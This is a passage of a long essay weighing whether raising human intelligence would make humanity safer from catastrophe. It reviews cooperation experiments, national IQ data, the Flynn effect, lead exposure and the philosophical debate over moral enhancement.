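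Von Neumann's case shows that extraordinary intelligence does not guarantee caution about nuclear war, but hardly anyone claims that it does. A useful test would check whether, among all the scientists and officials who advised on nuclear weapons in 1950, the cleverer ones were more likely to want an attack, but nobody has done this. People remember von Neumann because it is startling that such a clever man wanted an attack, which is a reason to suspect that he was unusual.

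### An adult's strength in a child

*HIA and X-risk part 2* includes the objection that augmentation would make people more capable but not wiser. A three-year-old who suddenly had an adult's strength would cause a disaster unless he also had an adult's self-control. According to the objection, humanity is already in danger because it pursues technology competently but unwisely, so raising competence alone would add to the danger.

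One reader called this the strongest argument against augmentation. Because IQ tests are the most widely used measure of intelligence, he wrote, the first methods would probably target IQ and produce large numbers of people with exceptional technical ability but ordinary wisdom. He would have preferred to raise scores on a wisdom test, or "WQ", but no good enough test exists, and collecting the data would take too long.

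The analogy assumes that strength and self-control are separate. The correlations between intelligence and wisdom are small but mostly above zero, so the child would gain some self-control along with the strength. That may not be enough. If danger depends on the gap between capability and wisdom, and capability rises by two standard deviations while wisdom rises by 0.6 of one, the gap widens. If people instead need a certain minimum of wisdom to handle a given technology, any increase helps as long as the technology doesn't become more dangerous, but it probably would, because the same people would be inventing more of it.

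The analogy also depends on the child being three years old. An ordinary adult who woke up twice as strong would break a few door handles and then adjust, because she already has enough self-control for much more strength than she has. So the analogy only persuades someone who already believes that humanity is like a small child. It also leaves out the parents, who could still pick the child up if everyone in the house became stronger at once.

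tsvibt, who wrote the essay, replied to the reader that he would like to find a way to measure wisdom. He thinks better ideas passed from person to person, together with some extra intelligence, could make people wiser. Research on distancing supports him to some extent, since it shows that people can learn to reason more wisely about their own problems. Some funders in the field also want to increase more than IQ. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a call for proposals on augmentation, lists wisdom, strategic ability and deep empathy among the capacities to increase. Increasing them would be hard. Embryo selection, for instance, needs reliable scores on a trait from a large number of people, and no such data exist for wisdom.

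### The people who do not work on AI risk

A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that very few people with IQs above 145 work on AI risk, and gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example. He wrote that ten years ago one could say these people had never thought about AI, but now they have all heard of it. He concluded that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and what to do about them, hardly increases with intelligence. As further evidence, he cited how long it took anyone to write down quite obvious arguments about AI strategy. If he is right, augmentation would do little to increase strategic competence, which is what humanity lacks most, and it could create more and harder strategic problems.

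tsvibt replied that he was still thinking this through. His guess, that strategic competence takes unidentified traits as well as high intelligence, also covers other rare abilities, such as solving deep philosophical problems, organising large groups and fully understanding how someone else thinks. Extra IQ is a poor substitute for those traits, but not a useless one. For example, someone with no gift for empathy can work out what another person feels, if she is very clever and tries very hard. He concluded that raising intelligence would still be very valuable, but so would finding out how to influence the other traits and giving augmented children a sane community to grow up in.

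The reader's evidence is weaker than it seems because he doesn't compare the rate at which very intelligent people work on AI risk with the rate for everyone else. Suppose 2,000 people in the world work on it and half of them have IQs above 145. About 11 million people have IQs that high, so only one in 11,000 of them would work on AI risk, which is "almost none". But only about one in eight million of the remaining eight billion people would. On these invented figures, very intelligent people would be more than 700 times as likely to work on the problem as everyone else. To show that intelligence makes little difference, the reader would have to show that the two rates are close.

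He also assumed that anyone with good strategic judgement would agree with him about AI. Many very able people have considered the risk and think it is small or far away, or that somebody else is better placed to deal with it. Others agree that the risk is large but still prefer to work on number theory, which may be a fault of motive rather than judgement. Calling them all strategically incompetent is fair only if the danger is as great as he thinks.

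In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The superforecasters' better general record of judgement may be a reason to give the lower figure more weight, but both groups were too sceptical about AI progress in mathematics, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

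## Whether cleverer groups and populations act better

People handle dangerous technology in groups. Governments negotiate with rivals, laboratories depend on every technician, and voters choose the people who decide. These interactions could amplify small gains in individual judgement or cancel them out.

### Cooperation between strangers

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had students play several games for money, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players chose, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 48 points. If only one defected, he got 50 and his partner got 12. If both defected, each got 25. As with two countries deciding whether to build a weapon, each player did better in that round by defecting, whatever the other did. But after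 each round, the same two people had a 75% chance of playing another.

The students had taken a test of abstract reasoning two days earlier, and the researchers put the higher and lower scorers in separate sessions without telling them why. At first the two groups cooperated about equally often. By the end of the 45-minute session, the higher scorers were cooperating 80 to 90% of the time and the lower scorers about 40%.

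The cleverer students were no more likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, both groups cooperated little in all but one session. Proto and colleagues trace much of the difference between the groups to lower scorers more often defecting just after both players had cooperated, a mistake that gained them 2 points but lost them their partner's trust. In two other games, where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the groups kept their agreements about equally well. Agreeable people cooperated more in the first round, but this difference had mostly disappeared by the end.

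The researchers also ran sessions that mixed people of all scores. Cooperation in these was not significantly lower than in the high-scoring sessions, and the lower scorers seemed to make fewer mistakes than when they played only each other. By the end they earned almost as much as the higher scorers, so the cleverer players don't seem to have exploited them. If real societies worked like this, augmenting some people could improve how everyone behaves.

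However, the players in those sessions didn't know how intelligent their partners were. When Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players this in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because cleverer players put less trust in less able partners. People would often know who had been augmented, or at least which countries had an augmentation programme.

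The economist Garett Jones had earlier found a similar pattern across universities in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (2008). He pooled 36 prisoner's dilemma experiments from 1959 to 2003 and found that students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every 100 points on their university's average SAT score. He had no scores for the players themselves, and students at selective universities also differ from other students in wealth and upbringing. Sorting students within a single university, as Proto and colleagues did, largely removes that problem. But even their lower-scoring group were university students, so the experiment shows little about people of below-average ability.

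Bargaining experiments have had similar results. Jones, in *Hive Mind*, describes two from Vanderbilt University. In the first, students haggled over the price of tin, and those with higher scores on a business school entrance test did no better. In the second, one student played the developer of a shopping mall and another played a large store, and they had to agree on many details, such as opening hours and who would pay for the escalator. Pairs with higher average scores found more arrangements that benefited both sides. Negotiating an arms control treaty is more like negotiating over the mall than over the tin, since each side can give up something it values little for something it values a lot.

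### When there is no second round

Cooperation in these games depends on the future. Suppose your partner cooperates until you betray him and then defects for good. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating earns you more than defecting when

48 / (1 − δ) > 50 + 25δ / (1 − δ)

This holds whenever δ is above 0.08. But if your partner always defects, you lose 13 points by cooperating first. The last column of the table shows how likely a cooperative partner has to be before cooperating earns you more points on average.

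| Chance of another round | Expected total from cooperating with a cooperative partner | Expected total from defecting against him | Chance of a cooperative partner needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 192 | 125 | 16% |
| 50% | 96 | 75 | 38% |
| None | 48 | 50 | Cooperating never pays |

A rivalry in which one side can make a single irreversible move is more like the last row. If a surprise attack would disarm the other country for good, nobody would be left to punish the attacker. A government that could expect 192 points from lasting peace will still attack if it values victory at more than 192, or if it thinks its rival is about to attack first. Greater foresight may not help, because a far-sighted government gives more weight to future decades of dominance as well as to future decades of peace.

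Proto and colleagues' experiment at Warwick gives another reason for caution. The two groups cooperated equally often at first, and the cleverer students came to cooperate more only as they gained experience, which nobody can do in a rivalry that allows one move.

Evidence from single-round games is mixed. About half of players cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, although defecting earns more, and in some experiments the more intelligent players were more likely to defect. But Jones describes an experiment at a truck-driving school in which each trainee could send money to another, who was free to keep it all. Trainees with higher IQs sent more.

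Real rivals usually deal with each other many times before either can make a decisive move. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades negotiating over test bans, inspections and hotlines. More intelligent governments might handle these smaller dealings better and so never reach the point where one move decides everything. The experiments support this possibility more than they support the idea that clever rivals would hold back once they reached that point.

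### Groups working on the same side

People in a cabinet or a laboratory mostly want the same result, and their difficulty is combining what they know. Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made joint moral judgements and negotiated over scarce resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor, *c*, accounted for about 43% of the differences between groups. In the first of two studies, *c* correlated at 0.52 with how well a group then played checkers against a computer.

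A group's collective intelligence, *c*, correlated at only 0.15 with its members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with that of its cleverest member. It correlated more strongly, at 0.26, with skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower on *c*, with a correlation of −0.41. Woolley and her colleagues suggested that raising a group's intelligence would be much easier than raising a person's.

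Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, tested these claims in three studies with 312 people and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group scores. Taking turns to speak, which had mattered so much in the 2010 study, made no reliable difference.

Pooling the studies has not settled the dispute. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did. But Woolley and Thomas Malone co-wrote both this paper and the 2010 study. According to *g versus c*, every attempt by Woolley's circle to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part. The same review found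 a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on later tasks. The correlation for members' average IQ was only 0.06, but that figure came from just five samples. Three earlier meta-analyses had found an average of 0.28 for IQ, so neither measure is clearly the better predictor.

The kind of task may matter too. *High-performing teams* cites research in which a single factor appeared only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, while tasks involving conflict, mixed motives and planning needed several. Governing a dangerous technology mostly involves tasks of the second kind.

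Even a correlation of 0.15 is less discouraging for augmentation than it looks. The average IQs of randomly formed groups of three vary less than individual IQs, with a standard deviation of about 8.7 points instead of 15, so adding 30 points to every member would raise a group's average by about 3.5 standard deviations. If the correlation of 0.15 is wholly causal and holds that far outside the data, the group's performance would improve by about half a standard deviation, enough for an average group to overtake about 70% of ordinary groups. With a correlation of 0.28, it would overtake about 83%, and with one of 0.06, about 58%.

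A chairman can immediately start making sure that everyone speaks, at almost no cost. If the 2010 results are right, improving a group's turn-taking by one standard deviation would help it nearly as much as raising every member's IQ by 30 points.

### A nation's average

Jones thinks intelligence matters far more for countries than for small groups or individuals. His argument starts from the finding that people with higher test scores earn only moderately more than others in the same country, while countries whose average scores are in the top tenth are about eight times as rich as those in the bottom tenth. He once estimated that IQ mattered about six times as much for nations as for individuals, in a passage that the Overcoming Bias post *Hive Mind* quotes.

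He attributes the difference to side effects. People with higher scores tend to save more, cooperate more and remember more about politics, all of which benefits their neighbours. People also copy those around them, which multiplies the other effects. And some work goes wrong if anyone makes a mistake. If staff get each step of a 20-step laboratory procedure right 99% of the time, the whole procedure goes right about 82% of the time. At 99.5% per step, that rises to about 90%.

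The last effect, cooperation and informed voting all bear directly on safety. Saving mainly makes a country richer, which means it can build more hospitals but also more dangerous technology.

A simpler solution to Jones's puzzle is that much of the relationship between countries' test scores and their growth isn't causal. The economists Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko found in 2000 that test scores predicted growth much better for nations than for individuals. They concluded that comparing countries probably overstated the effect of the scores. Rich countries have better food, schools and hospitals, all of which raise test scores.

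The psychologist Heiner Rindermann made the same kind of comparison for politics, reporting in 2008 that countries with higher average ability were more democratic, had stronger rule of law and gave their citizens more liberty. He tried to separate cause from effect by comparing measurements taken at different times, and found that education and ability predicted later democracy better than democracy predicted later ability, even after he allowed for wealth. He suggested that cleverer citizens seek more information and reason about morality at a higher level.

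In the 2009 online exchange, Roko cited this study as evidence that raising intelligence would improve government. A commenter replied that good government can also raise intelligence, through better nutrition, health care and schools. Roko admitted that he had come across the study by chance and hadn't looked for evidence against his view.

Rindermann's comparison over time only partly answers the commenter, because a third factor could have produced both results. A country that built good schools early may also have built good courts early, and the effects on test scores may have appeared first. Countries are also not independent cases. Denmark, Norway and Sweden have similar laws, schools and histories, so they provide much less evidence than three unrelated countries would.

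Some evidence suggests that high test scores can come before wealth. *Hive Mind* (2016), a blogger's review of Jones's book, points out that Hong Kong and Taiwan had high scores in the 1960s, before they became rich. Saudi Arabia became rich through oil, and its scores stayed lower. These cases support Jones on prosperity much more than they support Rindermann on democracy. Taiwan was under martial law until 1987, and Hong Kong has never been a full democracy. China and Singapore also do very well on international tests, and neither is a full democracy.

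Democracy is an imperfect guide to how safely a country handles dangerous technology. The United States was a democracy when it became the first country to build nuclear weapons and the only one to use them in war.

### The trouble with national IQ scores

Many of these studies, including some of Jones's, rely on national IQ averages compiled by the psychologist Richard Lynn. Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published figures for 185 countries in 2002, but they had test results for only 81 and estimated the rest from neighbouring or similar countries. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish home for the developmentally disabled. In a later version, the figure for Angola was based on 19 people in a malaria study, and the figure for Eritrea came from children in orphanages.

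Lynn and Vanhanen also chose studies in a way that lowered some averages. They put the average IQ for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues reviewed the same literature in 2010, using explicit rules for including studies, and got about 82 by British norms. They added that nobody had established whether Western tests measure the same ability in African countries. If the test puzzles are harder for people who have never seen such puzzles, a low average partly reflects unfamiliarity with them.

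Some journals have acted on the criticism. In 2020 *Psychological Science* retracted an article on religion, IQ and violent crime at its authors' request, after critics attacked its use of Lynn's figures. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that Elsevier, which publishes the journal *Intelligence*, was reviewing Lynn's papers.

Some comparisons are still useful despite the bad data for poor countries. International school tests use much larger and better samples, and Rindermann used them alongside IQ tests. But the school tests measure schooling more directly, which again raises the question of whether good government produces good scores.

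### A century of rising scores

Following one country through time avoids some of these problems, because its location, language and religion change slowly. If higher scores make people handle dangerous technology better, a century of rising scores (the Flynn effect) should have made a visible difference.

In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek pooled results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found that IQ scores rose by about 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose by about 4 points a decade on abstract puzzles and about half that on tests of knowledge and vocabulary. Better food, less disease, smaller families and longer schooling may all have contributed. Practice may have too, since children today see far more diagrams and abstract categories than earlier generations did.

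Much of this rise in test scores may not be a gain in *g*, the general factor of intelligence. If *g* had risen, scores should have improved most on the tests that measure it best. Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier found in 2013 that scores had tended to improve less on those tests.

In some countries the trend has reversed. Nearly every young Norwegian man used to take an intelligence test before military service, which allowed Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg to compare brothers born between 1962 and 1991. In their 2018 study, scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and fell for those born later, both overall and within families. Because brothers have the same parents, the decline can't simply be due to immigration or to less intelligent people having more children. Something in the environment must have changed, perhaps in schools, health or how children spend their time.

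In *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the magazine *Reason*, answers two philosophers who feared that enhancement would help people build weapons. He points to the Flynn effect, noting that Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002. The world had about six international conflicts a year in the 1950s but fewer than one a year after 2000, and in 2008 organised violence killed fewer civilians than in any year since records began in 1989. Bailey concludes only that greater intelligence does not inevitably lead to more violence, and his figures support that.

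The IQ gains are much weaker evidence that intelligence made the world safer. The 70 years in which Americans made those gains include the Second World War, the deadliest in history. Large wars are also so rare that a long peace can easily be luck. Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from chance. Nuclear deterrence, trade and the end of the Cold War could also explain the peace. If the gains were not mainly in *g*, the evidence is weaker still.

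Violence has also increased since Bailey wrote. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since its records began in 1946. Most of the fighting was far from the countries where scores had fallen, so the reversal of the Flynn effect is a poor explanation for these wars, even for those who credit the effect with the earlier peace.

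Another measure is how long governments take to act on a credible warning, and this delay has not consistently shrunk as intelligence test scores have risen. The physician Alice Hamilton warned American officials in 1925 that leaded petrol would poison the public, and the United States began to phase it out about fifty years later. Governments took only thirteen years to act on the threat to the ozone layer, but scientists warned President Lyndon Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965, and world emissions were still rising almost sixty years later.

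Norway is a small test case for falling IQ scores. Its road deaths fell from 560 in 1970 to 93 in 2020, although there were far more cars and many of the drivers in 2020 came from the generations with falling scores. Seat belts, better roads and stricter drink-driving laws evidently mattered much more than a few IQ points. But scores may take a long time to affect national policy, since Norwegians born after 1975 are only now reaching the age at which people run ministries and large companies.

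### What lead did

Leaded petrol is the nearest thing to an experiment in lowering a population's intelligence. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children from seven studies and found that a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about 4 IQ points. Young American children averaged about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s and average less than 1 today.

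Poor children often absorb more lead than rich ones, so poverty could explain part of the link between lead and lower IQ. In Dunedin, New Zealand, however, rich and poor children had similar exposure. Aaron Reuben and colleagues followed 565 of them and reported in 2017 that each additional 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood at age 11 was associated with an IQ about 1.6 points lower at age 38.

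McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that exposure to lead had lowered Americans' IQs by a total of 824 million points. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, about 5.9 points on average. If everyone born in those years had lost that amount, lead would have reduced the number of them with IQs above 145 by about three quarters. Nobody seems to have noticed such a shortage, but hardly anyone has looked, and the Flynn effect was raising scores over the same period.

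That generation is now between 55 and 60, an age at which many people hold their most powerful jobs. If a loss of 6 points makes a population worse at handling danger, this generation should be making slightly worse decisions than people a little older or younger. This would be very hard to detect, because people of different ages run every ministry and company together, and they face different problems than their predecessors did.

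Several researchers have credited the removal of lead with much of the fall in violent crime since the early 1990s. A 2022 meta-analysis by Anthony Higney, Nick Hanley and Mirko Moro found that published studies overstate the effect and that lead probably doesn't explain most of the fall.

Even a large effect of lead on crime would not show that lower intelligence was responsible, because lead seems to affect character too. In a 2021 study of more than 1.5 million people, Ted Schwaba and colleagues found that those who grew up with more lead in the air were less agreeable and less conscientious as adults. People who are quicker to anger and worse at keeping promises may do more harm at any IQ, so removing lead does not isolate the effect of higher intelligence.

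## Smarter wrongdoers and the case for moral enhancement

Lead seems to have changed people's characters as well as their IQs, and augmentation might raise IQ without improving character at all. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think this would be dangerous. They said so in a 2008 paper and at greater length in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, a critical reply, quotes the five steps of the 2008 argument, which are roughly these:

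1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which augmentation would speed up, allows ever smaller groups, and eventually single people, to harm millions.
3. A very large population is bound to contain a few people who want to do this, unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
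5. So scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse", and augmentation makes it more so, until effective moral enhancement exists.

Moral enhancement means changing people's dispositions, by biomedical or other means, so that they are more altruistic or just. Parents and teachers have always tried to do this. Persson and Savulescu want to use drugs or genetic changes as well, because they think morality has improved very little compared with technology since the time of Confucius and Socrates.

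They call the worst outcome "Ultimate Harm", which they define as making worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. This is slightly narrower than an existential catastrophe. A virus that killed every human but spared other animals would be an existential catastrophe, but not Ultimate Harm if some of those animals had lives worth living.

Step 5 is a weaker claim than many readers have thought. Harris thinks Persson and Savulescu want to pause cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready, and he calls their claim to have left the overall balance open "disingenuous". He has some grounds, since they also say in their 2008 paper that the extra risk is unacceptable and that eliminating it would require morally enhancing everyone. But in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they denied wanting such a pause and asked why research could not pursue both kinds of enhancement.

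Hardly anyone denies the mild version of their conclusion, that augmentation has at least one drawback. Whether the drawback outweighs the benefits depends on how large it is.

### How easy it is to do harm

A driver in a crowded city could kill a dozen people on any day, but Persson and Savulescu point out that hardly anyone gets a daily chance to save a dozen. Harris answers with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a Dutch film director who probably saved the 290 people on a flight to Detroit in December 2009 by jumping on a man who was trying to set off a bomb. But Schuringa had this chance only because the bomber was trying to kill them.

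Harris also cites the eradication of smallpox, which has saved more lives than most wars have taken. Persson and Savulescu reply that spreading the disease was far easier than stopping it, since colonists could do it with infected blankets and no knowledge of medicine.

Like tsvibt in his surgeon example, they start from the fact that a complicated thing is easier to damage than to mend or maintain, but they draw a gloomier conclusion. Killing someone takes away her whole future, while saving her life once does not guarantee the rest of it. Similarly, someone who shot the owner of a doomsday machine would save the world that day, but another person could build a new machine the next day.

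This is convincing as a claim about opportunities, but how much harm people do also depends on what they want, and almost no driver wants to attack a crowd. The few who carry out such attacks kill dozens of people, and societies survive. Ultimate Harm requires a weapon that lets one such person destroy everything, and someone both willing and able to use it.

### Eleven people or 182

Nobody knows how many people like that there are, or how augmentation would change the number. The following figures are purely illustrative.

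Suppose that one in a million of the world's 8 billion people, or 8,000 people, is intent on mass killing, regardless of IQ. If only those with IQs above 145 are capable of it, about 11 of them are dangerous. Raising everyone's IQ by 15 points would increase that number to about 182, because a small shift in a bell curve has a large effect at its edge. If each of them has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in any year, the yearly risk rises from about 1% to about 17%. Better protection would have to cut each person's chance about 17-fold, to roughly 0.006% a year, to bring the yearly risk back to about 1%.

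The size of the increase depends on how difficult the attack is.

| IQ needed for the attack | Capable wrongdoers now | After everyone gains 15 points | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 8,000 | 8,000 | None |
| 115 | 1,269 | 4,000 | 3-fold |
| 130 | 182 | 1,269 | 7-fold |
| 145 | 11 | 182 | 17-fold |
| 160 | 0.25 | 11 | 43-fold |

Raising human intelligence makes the greatest proportional difference to attacks that are now almost impossible. But if science finds a way to cause catastrophe that anyone can carry out, the intelligence of wrongdoers will hardly matter.

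The table assumes that the IQ needed for an attack stays the same when everyone becomes cleverer. That is reasonable for natural obstacles, since a virus doesn't become harder to modify because more people understand it. But attackers also have to get past other people, such as detectives or the staff who check orders for laboratory supplies, who would be cleverer too. If the attack then takes an IQ of 160 instead of 145, the number of capable wrongdoers is still 11. Real attackers face both kinds of obstacle, so on these figures the increase would probably be between none and 17-fold.

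### What holds wrongdoers back

The calculation also assumes that malice is equally common at every level of intelligence, which is probably false. In a 2012 study of about 700,000 Swedish men, Thomas Frisell and colleagues found that those with lower test scores were more likely to have been convicted of violent crime. The link was weaker when they compared brothers, which suggests that family background explains part of it.

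However, ordinary violence is a poor guide to planned mass murder. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog collected the biographies of violent Islamist extremists and found that many had been to university and that engineers were heavily overrepresented.

Even if intelligence and decency were strongly linked, raising everyone's intelligence could increase the danger. Suppose every extra 15 IQ points halved the chance that a person was bent on mass killing. If everyone gained 15 points, the number of such people would fall from 8,000 to 4,000. Their average IQ would have been only about 90 before the gain, so the number above 145 would rise from about one to about 14, or about 16-fold before rounding. Both numbers are much smaller than in the first calculation.

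A better reason to doubt the 17-fold increase is that intelligence may not be what limits these people. Slate gives the example of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a Harvard-educated mathematician who attacked people with home-made bombs because he hated industrial technology. He killed three people in 17 years. Timothy McVeigh, a former soldier with no degree, killed 168 in Oklahoma City in 1995 with a lorry full of fertiliser and fuel.

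The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, including a virologist. In the early 1990s its members tried several times to attack Japanese cities with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but apparently killed nobody. The anthrax they sprayed in Tokyo was a harmless strain used in vaccines. In 1995 they released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the attack might have killed.

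Secrecy, haste and a lack of practical experience seem to have held the sect back more than limited intelligence did. But smarter members might have learned the missing skills faster, and one of them might have noticed that the anthrax was harmless. Intelligence is probably one of several limits on such groups, so raising it would make them more dangerous, but by less than the calculation suggests.

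### Harm without hatred

Persson and Savulescu's argument has come to rely less on people who want to destroy everything. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, they grant that people rarely, if ever, do harm simply because it is bad. People do it as a means to something else, as a side effect, or by mistake. But people also favour themselves and those close to them, and because harm is so easy to do, someone who pursues a small benefit for her own side can do great damage to everyone else.

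The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 may be an example. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had sent them, partly to revive support for the anthrax vaccine he worked on. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

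This version of the argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a guess about how many people want to end the world. Governments and companies regularly risk other people's lives for their own gain. But this version is also a weaker case against augmentation, because people who do harm by mistake could avoid some of it by thinking better. Persson and Savulescu now say that cognitive enhancement is perhaps necessary too, so that people can better predict the consequences of their actions.

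### Whether thinking better makes people better

Harris goes much further and says that moral enhancement must largely consist of cognitive enhancement. He argues that racism, for example, rests on false beliefs and reckless generalisations rather than a gut reaction like a fear of spiders. People can correct these errors, and he says they have corrected many in the last hundred years.

Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps, but suspect that tolerance is often superficial and disappears when resources run short, as they suggest with the examples of the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They also argue against Harris from his own admission that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. More knowledge cannot be the whole remedy for people who already know what is right and don't do it.

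Harris's example supports education more than augmentation. He credits the decline of racism to schooling, public disapproval and new laws, none of which is a rise in IQ. Tests of bias also give little reason to expect cleverer people to be fairer to the other side.

In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2015), Carter and Gordon question whether the two are separate. They describe Derek, who memorises so many sports statistics that he loses his friends and can no longer make everyday decisions. He knows more facts than most people, but his mind isn't flourishing, because he lacks wisdom. They say that cognitive enhancement properly aims at a flourishing mind, so it must include wisdom. Wisdom, they add, is also a moral good, since most philosophers think a wise person cannot be wicked. Moral enhancement can also be cognitive, because moral feelings include judgements. Gratitude, for instance,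 includes the judgement that someone has done you a favour.

This is a good argument about what enhancement ought to mean, but it does not show that a method of raising IQ would also make people wiser. If Derek gained 30 IQ points, he might just memorise more statistics. Carter and Gordon can refuse to call such a gain cognitive enhancement, but it may still be what clinics offer.

They suggest ignoring the labels "cognitive" and "moral" and asking whether each method would make people treat each other better or worse, and whether it would make someone more likely to invent or use a destructive technology.

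The same questions apply to methods that sound moral. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a review of experiments, warns that stronger empathy may make people kinder to their own group and harsher when they retaliate against outsiders. A general with more empathy for his own soldiers might be more willing to bomb the enemy. Persson and Savulescu would answer that they also want to strengthen the sense of justice, but a treatment would have to strengthen empathy and the sense of justice together, and nobody knows how to do that.

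### Which enhancement comes first

Moral enhancement may require drugs or genetic changes that have not been invented yet. In *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), Fenton pointed out that this creates a dilemma for Persson and Savulescu. Scientific progress gives wrongdoers better weapons, but slowing it would prevent moral enhancement and leave humanity as dangerous as it is now. Persson and Savulescu accept this. Since there is almost no chance of undoing humanity's power to destroy, they think its only hope is to control that power, and moral enhancement depends on further scientific progress.

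Fenton also thinks they undervalue the benefits of science. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery that it would be "almost crazy" to enter, with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. She replies that the gain is small only for people who already live well. Someone whose crops have failed or whose child has an incurable disease could gain a great deal.

Going without augmentation is also risky. Fenton's example is climate change, which she says people will "almost certainly" fail to solve without augmentation. That was too pessimistic, at least about technology, since solar power became more than 80% cheaper in the decade after she wrote, without any augmentation. But the risk of augmentation still has to be compared with the risk of doing without it.

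In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2023), Gordon and Ragonese proposed a solution to this problem. At first, only scientists working on moral enhancement would have access to new cognitive enhancements. Once they had developed a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone could have it, and people who accepted it could then have cognitive enhancement too.

One of those scientists might be a would-be mass killer. Gordon and Ragonese reply that such people are extremely rare in a small, selected group, and that psychological screening would make them rarer still. If the rate is one in a million, a group of 10,000 scientists has about a 1% chance of including one. But if the FBI was right about Ivins, a laboratory can contain a murderer even when its staff are selected for expertise and loyalty and undergo security checks.

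Keeping the enhancement within the group is a bigger problem. Gordon and Ragonese concede that it might spread to the public, but consider this a risk worth taking. Their second stage also suits a pill better than embryo selection. An embryo cannot agree to moral enhancement in return for a higher IQ, and parents who accept that bargain for their child might refuse it for themselves.

### Freedom and volunteers

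Harris's other main objection is that moral enhancement could take away the freedom to do wrong. He quotes John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". According to Harris, there is no virtue in doing what you have no choice but to do.

Persson and Savulescu argue that moral enhancement would not take away people's freedom, whether or not freedom is compatible with determinism. If people can be free even though causes fully determine what they do, then they are still free when those causes are changed so that they do what they think is right. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, then no treatment could fully determine them either. A morally enhanced person would refrain from murder for the same reasons as an ordinary decent person, and nobody thinks decent people are unfree because they can't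 bring themselves to kill.

This works well when a person chooses the treatment but much less well when a government forces it on people, and the 2008 paper held that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. Savulescu and Persson later imagined a "god machine", which would remove a person's wish to do something seriously immoral as soon as she formed it.

Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, call this a police machine and ask who would control it. They take the danger from small groups seriously, but fear that preventing someone from making a new disease in a basement would require so much surveillance that it could lead to totalitarian rule. They propose voluntary moral enhancement as an alternative to both extinction and tyranny. It would encourage people to think long-term and respect others' liberty.

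The people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to volunteer. If 90% of the public accepted it but only 10% of the 8,000 would-be killers did, 7,200 of them would be left even if the treatment worked perfectly. Making it compulsory would reach more of them, but the officials who designed and ran the programme would start out with the same moral failings as everyone else.

A voluntary programme looks more promising for preventing harm that isn't motivated by hatred. A minister who neglects future generations, or a scientist who is too attached to her own project, may want to be better. If enough voters also wanted to be better, they might be more willing to pay for inspections and accept treaties.

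Harris says he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival. People can choose freedom over survival for themselves, but with Ultimate Harm they would also be making that choice for everyone else.

### Terror and error

Phil Torres, who wrote the Slate article and now writes as Émile P. Torres, distinguishes "agential terror," in which people destroy humanity on purpose, from "agential error," in which they do it by mistake.

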